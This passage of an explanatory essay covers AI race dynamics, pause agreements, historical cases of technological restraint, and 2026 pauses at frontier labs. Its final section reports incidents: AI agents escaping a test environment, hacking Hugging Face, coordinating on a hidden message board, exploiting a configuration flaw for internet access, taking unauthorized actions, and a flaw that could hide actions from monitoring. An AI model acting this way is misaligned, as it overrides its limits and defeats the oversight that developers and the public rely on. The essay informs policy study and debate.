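- Above 10%, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

In general, if safety research moves at a fraction g of the top speed, and a firm's own progress and its rival's progress change its profits at rates α and β, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety research lowers both, because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. At four fifths of the top speed instead of half, the cutoffs would be 1% and 4%.

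Firms that are level with each other and already past the threshold can pause until safety research catches up, but they lose growth in the meantime, and the models they have already built remain dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms pause if they are only slightly past the threshold and race if they are far beyond it. In the example, with a risk of 5% a year and future profits discounted at 8%, they would pause if safety research needed less than about six years to catch up, and race otherwise.

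So restraint fails where safety has fallen furthest behind. This result depends partly on the assumption that each further step past the threshold adds no more risk than the one before. If risk rose more and more steeply with capability, firms far past the threshold might have more reason to stop.

When one firm is ahead, it can pause until its rival catches up, after which both keep to the threshold. But this benefits the leader only if the rival then slows down. Fudenberg and Koh calculate a case in the middle range where the rival never slows, and a leader that tries pacing ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a firm that cares only about profit would avoid it.

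Secrecy makes cheating more attractive because a firm could race while its new models were still in-house and build a lead before its rival responded. In the example, if the risk were 5% a year, pacing would hold with a delay of up to about six years between building a model and revealing it, but at 3% the limit would be only about 14 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

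The firms in this model lose only their profits in a disaster. Both firms in the example would race at a risk of 2% a year, which would mean 160 million expected deaths a year if the disaster were human extinction. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about society's losses would pace more readily. Firms that don't care may still restrain each other, but only once the danger is far higher than most other people would accept.

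### Why an agreement may run out of time

Governments that agree to pause need time to respond if the other side cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) studied how that time changes during a pause. Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

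Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the model, the leader's program alone has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed, and the follower is six months behind. That lag is close to the six to seven months between the United States and China in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to draw level, twice its lag. It gets most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and the closer it comes, the less there is left to learn. If a is the speed of its own research, G the gap, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning, the catch-up time at constant speeds is

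ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

If the follower is six months of progress behind and gets a fifth of its speed from its own research and the rest from learning, then a is 0.2, δ is about 0.13, and the follower takes about 12 months to close the gap. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would take six months.

In this scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, and to 27% if both pause for 12 months. The follower's participation lowers the chance by only two more points because most of the danger comes from the leader. A leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or lose its lead, but if both countries agree to pause, they could do so for 24 months, lowering the chance to 7%, or for 36 months, lowering it to 2.3%.

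These results assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, for instance because it uses its AI to block dangerous projects elsewhere. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 99% with racing, 94% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 79% if both pause for 24 months. Gan also set the pace of safety research so that a year's delay would cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 40%, so the large benefits of pausing come partly from that assumption.

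During the pause, the countries keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months. The later a country breaks the agreement, the more computing power it has. The follower could therefore catch up faster, even though the visible gap stays the same. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a secret program would be good enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later the follower could catch up in 8.6 months.

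To find out when an agreement stops being worthwhile, Gan gave each country 2.5 points for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1 for a race and 0.6 for holding back while the other side pulls ahead. If inspectors discover the cheating while the other country can still catch up, that country restarts and both get 1. Cheating then doesn't pay if the chance of discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or 32%. The shorter the catch-up time, the more intensive and costly the inspections needed to reach 32%.

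| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the agreement after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so the agreement holds until month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement holds until at least month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts. The agreement ends at month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months, or if a country needs two months to restart its program. If both countries must also do the same amount of safety research, cooperation is worth more and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

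Similar rivals have less time. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, no agreement would be possible at the standard inspection cost, but at half that cost an agreement could at least begin.

The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than 18.9 months. Its plan includes counting chips and auditing data centers. In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls only because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that also stopped countries from adding chips would keep it from falling. Such a treaty would be much more demanding, since the same chips are used to serve ordinary customers.

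The date of 18.9 months is uncertain. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs, and they assume milder risks than the rest of the scenario. With the scenario's own risks, a leader that discovered cheating early would rather stay paused than join a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. Its threat to restart would not be believable, and an agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the leader's full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, the agreement would end almost immediately, because a pause would be worth less. The catch-up time shrinks in all these versions, but nobody can tell how long an agreement could last without better numbers.

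### The case against racing, and the reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. For much of the argument, they grant advocates of racing that AGI could come soon, that it could give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate the world), and that rivals are racing or soon will be. They then revise the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in three steps.

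They lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several catastrophes more likely. A misaligned AI could take over, or a small group could misuse an obedient one. A country that feared defeat might start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could make societies collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to AI. Alignment research addresses only the risk of a misaligned AI. The others require laws, treaties and social change, which take time. Developers in a race would also fall behind if they stopped when a safety test went badly.

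Next, they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, since a small lead may not bring domination and rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data center. Rapid self-improvement might produce a bigger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI. Finally, they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could share safety research and lower the risk of war.

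After the first change, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. After the second, racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back. The game becomes a stag hunt only when cooperation is worth more than 3. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on countries being able to check and enforce an agreement, and they concede that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist.

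Advocates of racing can reply that the rival will race anyway. If so, most of the danger exists whatever one's own country does, and joining the race adds only a little more while making that country less likely to be subjugated. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, adds in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He thinks the most dangerous situation is a tight race in which neither side dares to be careful. His argument supports racing first and then using the lead to work on safety.

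Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too. In 2025 they saw no all-out race yet, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and companies were giving many advanced models away. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives who benefit from the idea of a race promoted it to American politicians. Their promotion matters if belief in a race helps cause one, but it is not evidence of what a rival government is doing.

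Aschenbrenner is right that a lead allows a developer to be more cautious. The leader in Gan's model can pause for a year only because it is ahead, and the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model is willing to pause at a lower C than the laggard. But a developer can also gain lead time without racing. In Gan's model, if the follower learns from the leader at half the rate, for instance because of better security, the catch-up time lengthens from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses all the extra time to pause, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%.

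The harder problem for Aschenbrenner's plan is that someone has to decide to stop and let the lead shrink. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. The three compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think this way are unlikely to stop when they are six months ahead.

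### Real payoffs, many companies and divided governments

The models are most useful for showing which conditions make restraint easier or harder. Quick detection and cheap inspections make it easier. A greater shared danger also helps, although in Gan's model the danger can be so great that nobody believes the threat to restart development.

The models also seem to disagree about whether openness helps. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about their rivals' progress, while Fudenberg and Koh found that firms restrain each other more easily when progress is visible. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use what they know to decide how much risk to take but cannot punish a rival later. This suggests transparency helps most when rivals have already agreed to slow down and can respond to a breach.

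Whether the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the payoffs, which no model can supply. Roussel and colleagues point to expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that governments now see a loss of control as more harmful than they did in 2023. That may well be true, but these signs don't show whether any government puts C at 0.5, 2 or 10. The officials themselves may not know, and they may disagree with one another.

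All three models from 2026 have only two players. In the stag hunt that opens this section, with L at 15, each side had to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. Suppose instead that a company has five rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of holding back, and that a single racer is enough to break the agreement. The chance that all five hold back is only 33%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

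They also treat each country as a single person with fixed aims. They point out that in the United States, the party in power is also trying to win the next presidential election, which is never more than four years away. A five-year pause would have to last through at least one election, and the winner might value a lead over China differently from the president who signed the agreement.

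## Earlier technologies that were held back, and some that were not

Some people who doubt that anyone can slow AI believe that nobody has ever delayed a useful technology on purpose. Past cases can test that belief.

Grace argues in her essay that restraint is ordinary and that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and much medical research among the valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

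Some of her evidence concerns neglect instead. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody tried hard to make a drug from it until 1939, while about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. The delay suggests that a large potential benefit is not always enough to make someone pursue a technology quickly, though it doesn't show that people can hold back on purpose.

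### What people have given up

For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, Grace's research group, AI Impacts, looked for cases in which someone had reason to expect substantial gains from a technology but left it alone because it would harm others. The group has investigated three cases in depth.

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, is one technology that has been held back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments, so nobody has gathered the evidence of safety that governments would want before using it.

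Nuclear power was also held back. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety rules made US plants ten times as expensive to build.

The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier, but researchers ran none until several vaccines had approval. AI Impacts' estimates of the lives lost as a result are rough. One of its summaries mentions many thousands, while its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives 100,000 to a million.

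These sums are large, but most of the money would not have gone to the people who held back. A drug company cannot charge for all the lives that an earlier vaccine saves, and no country could keep the benefits of a cooler planet to itself. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Regulators also had little to gain, since they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

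These cases weaken the common argument that if one country holds back, another will take over. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that countries building nuclear plants still use designs from before 1970, even though American rules apply only in America. Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Innovation depends on clusters of skilled people and capital that do not easily move abroad. This is less reassuring for AI, because China already has a strong industry only months behind.

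### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining genes from different sources. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg joined genes from the bacterium *E. coli* to DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumors. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA might get into living *E. coli*, which is common in the human gut. Berg could not be sure that his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments. Other researchers kept going, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put working genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

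In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, called for researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks. Its eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, although they were leaders in the work they were asking others to stop. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the moratorium, which was the first in the history of science.

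The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. There were 155 participants, including 21 journalists, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants voted by show of hands, and an overwhelming majority agreed that most research could resume under safeguards. In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines. Scientists doing the most dangerous work needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments they had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

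The moratorium lasted about seven months. No inspectors enforced it, but the field was small and its members wanted to publish their results. Once the guidelines were in place, the NIH, which funded the vast majority of the research, could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH could relax the guidelines because they allowed for amendment.

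Scientists who paused recombinant DNA research lost a little time and perhaps some priority over rivals, but no sales. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* noted that the technique had no practical application yet, although the organizers expected significant ones. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year after the conference. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) wrote that very few participants had foreseen how much the technology would change.

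Berg attributed the success partly to the warning coming from the scientists doing the work, before any entrenched opposition had formed. He doubted the same approach would work in later disputes, which often involve economic self-interest and deep ethical conflict. In AI, too, some of the people doing the work have raised concerns, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies have asked for the means to slow down. But their employers already sell AI products and so have a commercial interest in the outcome.

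### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool little more than a decade old, made it practical. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes a survey of 39 countries, which found that 25 banned the practice by law and four, including China, banned it by guidelines, which are harder to enforce.

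In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He had broken a norm that most of his profession shared, but nobody stopped him beforehand, and the world learned of the work when he announced it.

According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organizers of a summit in Hong Kong that month called clinical trials too risky for now but said it was time to define a path toward them. Other leading scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of CRISPR, asked for a moratorium. By July 2026, 70 countries had laws against heritable editing, according to Hunt (2026) in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*.

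No other researcher has publicly repeated what He Jiankui did. But until recently, parents who went without embryo editing were not missing out on a product that worked. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes or even the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, can change a single letter of the genetic code, and two studies in 2026 used it to edit human embryos far more precisely. The biologist Amander Clark told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered embryo editing a "non-starter", but that the work had made it a possible therapy again.

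As embryo editing improves, the temptation to use it grows. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that wants to prevent inherited diseases and hopes to persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials. One couple with a hereditary cancer syndrome in the family gave embryos to the company and also invested in it. Preventive, in San Francisco, is also working on embryo editing. One of its founders estimated that the procedure might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

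In May 2025, three gene-therapy organizations responded to the renewed interest by calling for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call in November, after reports about the startups (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). A company that found American law too strict could move to a country with looser rules, so the next few years will be a harder test of restraint than the previous ten. Anyone who wants to delay AI until enhancement has made people more capable may need restraint to last in AI but end in gene editing.

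### Weapons treaties with and without inspectors

Governments have more to fear than scientists do if others cheat on an agreement to hold back a technology. The United States gave up its biological weapons on its own in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned their development, production and stockpiling, but it set up no body to carry out inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its program, eventually employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer.

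In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had no clear inside account of the Soviet biological weapons program until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by comparison, inspectors who took more than about a year to find a secret program would be too late.

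The treaty had some value. AI Impacts notes that no country openly has a biological weapons program today, and that the taboo against such weapons is strong. But countries with nuclear weapons gave up little by renouncing biological ones, which are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own population, and one of the two most powerful signatories still cheated for about twenty years.

The same two rivals had much more success limiting missiles. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

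Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed and visited sites at short notice. They also lived beside one missile factory in each country and monitored what left through its gates. The right to inspect expired in 2001, after 13 years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Both sides had kept to the main terms for more than two decades, and the serious dispute came after the inspections had ended.

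The treaty left neither country defenseless, because each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. In a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Carl Shulman, who helped develop the "Racing to the Precipice" model, favors agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying its weapons alone. He would also oppose an early American AI pause that China does not join. The closest AI equivalent to a missile that inspectors can count is a chip or a data center, but these also have ordinary uses.

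### The Boeing 737 Max

In December 2010 Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, the main competitor of Boeing's 737. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. After American Airlines, a major customer, turned to Airbus in 2011, Boeing decided to put bigger engines on the 737 instead, which would take years less than designing a new plane. The engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically.

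Airlines wanted a plane that their pilots could fly without expensive new training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per 737 MAX if the pilots needed simulator training. Boeing left the plane's new flight-control software out of the pilots' manuals. The software relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

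Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Boeing's case with Asilomar, arguing that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back". Boeing could have spent another year on safety without a treaty, and it had strong reasons to avoid crashes, which cost it about $20 billion. But its managers underestimated the danger and saw clearly what they would lose to Airbus by waiting. Restraint also depended partly on Boeing's own judgment, because the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety work to the company's employees.

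After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. Regulators could halt a valuable product once people had seen the harm and knew which product to blame. An AI accident might have the same effect if it were serious enough to frighten people but left them able to respond.

### How frontier AI compares

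The cases differ in how much people gave up, whether outsiders could see a breach, how many parties had to agree, and whether ordinary people wanted the product.

| Case | Profit or military gain forgone | Visibility of a breach | Who had to agree | Public demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some months of research, no sales yet | Fairly high in a small field that publishes | Laboratories in several countries, many with the same funder | None yet, and some fear |
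| Heritable gene editing | Small so far, but growing | Low unless someone talks | Every country with capable clinics | Strong among some families |
| Biological weapons | Small for states with nuclear weapons | Very low without inspectors | All states | None |
| INF missiles, 1988–2019 | One class of weapon among many | High while inspections lasted | Two states | Little, with mass protests in Europe |
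| Boeing 737 Max, 2011–2019 | Large orders lost to Airbus | Low before the crashes | One company, or its regulator | Strong among airlines |
| Frontier AI | Very large, both commercial and military | High for big data centers, low for what runs in them | A few companies and at least two governments | Strong |

In its potential for profit, AI resembles the successful cases less than Boeing did. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors expect a return on that money, and an AI developer can collect much of the technology's value directly from customers, unlike a vaccine maker or a country that cools the climate. Both governments also expect military benefits.

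Demand also makes AI harder to restrain. Few voters felt any loss from limits on missiles or recombinant bacteria, but people who use AI at work would notice if it stopped improving. A rule that limited only new frontier models would probably meet less resistance than a ban on AI products, because people could keep the tools they already have.

The small number of parties involved is the feature of AI that most favors slowing it. In 2023 AI Impacts noted that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the AI supply chain. That makes agreement easier than in gene editing, where any well-equipped clinic might break it. A first step also does not always require agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older methods of control, such as referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began when one party adopted one rule without waiting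 for others.

The computing power needed for leading AI models is expensive and fairly easy to track, but AI Impacts observed that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a data center is training an AI or updating a search engine. Inspectors would therefore need access to records or to the computers themselves.

The greatest obstacle to restraining AI effectively may be the harm a single failure could do. Two nuclear plants create roughly twice the waste of one, so a rule that prevents most plants from being built prevents most of the harm. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, a rule that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still not be enough.

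### Whether these cases are hand-picked

AI Impacts studied promising examples of restraint rather than a random sample of technologies, and it did not count how often attempts at restraint failed. Its cases can therefore show that people sometimes hold back, but not how likely restraint is to work for AI.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, whose company Mechanize wants to automate jobs, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that people give up only technologies they can do without. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas. Human cloning would take decades to yield a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint tells us little. They say controls failed when a technology brought quick and unique advantages. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong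 encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit them. But in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. Some of those states could rely on American protection instead, which fits the argument about substitutes, but not every government that could have had the bomb wanted it.

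Maas also thinks that hindsight makes people underestimate how often technologies were held back and how much was given up by doing so. People remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they didn't. Once a project has ended, it is easy to assume that it would never have worked, even if officials at the time took it seriously and stopped for other reasons. Recombinant DNA supports part of this reply, because it turned out to be far more valuable than most people at Asilomar expected.

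But that example also supports Barnett and colleagues' argument. Restraint depends on how valuable a technology seems when people must decide, and the scientists at Asilomar did not know what they were delaying. AI companies and their investors believe they know what a slowdown would delay, and have committed hundreds of billions of dollars based on that belief. Maas himself lists conditions that have helped people hold back in the past, such as a long path to an uncertain payoff with nothing profitable to sell along the way, and finds them weaker or absent in AI.

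Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating" a technology's use may be possible, even if giving it up altogether is not. Their evidence is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of a year or two.

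## What AI companies did when they tried to slow down

Before the summer of 2026, no leading AI company had told the public that it had stopped training its best models over safety. Within six months, OpenAI had done so twice, and Anthropic had paused some training and then delayed its next model. These episodes test the claim that competition makes restraint impossible more directly than the missile and gene-editing cases can, because the companies had the rivals, customers and investors that are said to prevent it.

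### The 2023 letter and the promises that followed

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major company paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched an AI company, xAI, the same month.

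Musk's conduct fits well with the doubt that AI companies can slow down while they compete. The other companies' conduct is harder to interpret because their leaders also disagreed with the letter. Amodei still thinks that researchers could have done little with extra time in 2023, and a company whose leaders see no use for a pause will decline one even if it has no rivals.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to pause under conditions they wrote themselves. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI published a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, that December. Both companies later loosened their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped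 its unilateral promise and made any delay depend partly on whether it was ahead of its rivals.

Anthropic's June 2026 call for a worldwide slowdown was also conditional (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company would slow down only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

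This retreat is good evidence that competition weakens promises. But OpenAI kept one part of its framework, a commitment to pause development if a model reached "Critical", the highest level of danger. In August 2026 the company had to decide what that commitment meant.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had cooperated for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. Redwood Research, an outside safety group, concluded that the agents were trying to get a high score and had no longer-term plan, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

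The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out soon after the attack. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI signed it, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Within hours, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

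Within weeks, Gao's own employer, OpenAI, did stop part of its work. It suspended reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. RL is the stage after pretraining in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in hacking. The company used the time to cut its research computers off from the internet more thoroughly and to extend its monitoring.

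OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller runs and product work continued, as did some training of Astra itself in environments that met the new security rules. The pause therefore covered only the parts of development that OpenAI could not yet do securely.

Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model kept assuming it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

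OpenAI's first pause did not solve its problem. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped RL training and in-house use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dated the decision to 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, and outsiders could not tell which date was right.

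During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified the repairs. Even short pauses can thus give safety work time to catch up, at least when that work is finding and fixing security flaws, but alignment research may need much longer.

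### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had convinced Amodei that AI had to slow down. AI was speeding up AI research, and a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

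1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check how the company trains its models, as well as the finished models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
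3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, and to verify that everyone complies.

The first step is the only one a company can take alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The later steps depend on it because secrecy makes cheating on a slowdown more attractive, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, as Alberto recounted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Musk would never agree to one. Musk's endorsement is only weak evidence against this prediction, because it didn't require him to give anything up.

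Amodei believes that competition can spread caution as well as recklessness, and he calls competition that spreads caution a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account.

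Keeping the promise has been harder. The blogger Zvi wrote that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's first report on Anthropic covered 12 August to 29 October, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still able to publish its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speedup.

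### A limit based on perplexity

Companies that agreed to limit the growth of capability would need a common measure of it. Pachocki and OpenAI favor perplexity, which the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A tester gives the model a text and records the probability that the model assigned to each word before seeing it. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If the probabilities of N words are p₁ to p_N, then

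perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

Suppose a model gave four successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of their reciprocals is 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower scores are better, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

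Perplexity has some advantages over ordinary tests. Once models get full marks on an exam, the exam no longer shows which model is better, whereas prediction can keep improving for much longer. Perplexity also falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power in pretraining, so they can estimate before a large run whether the model will cross a limit.

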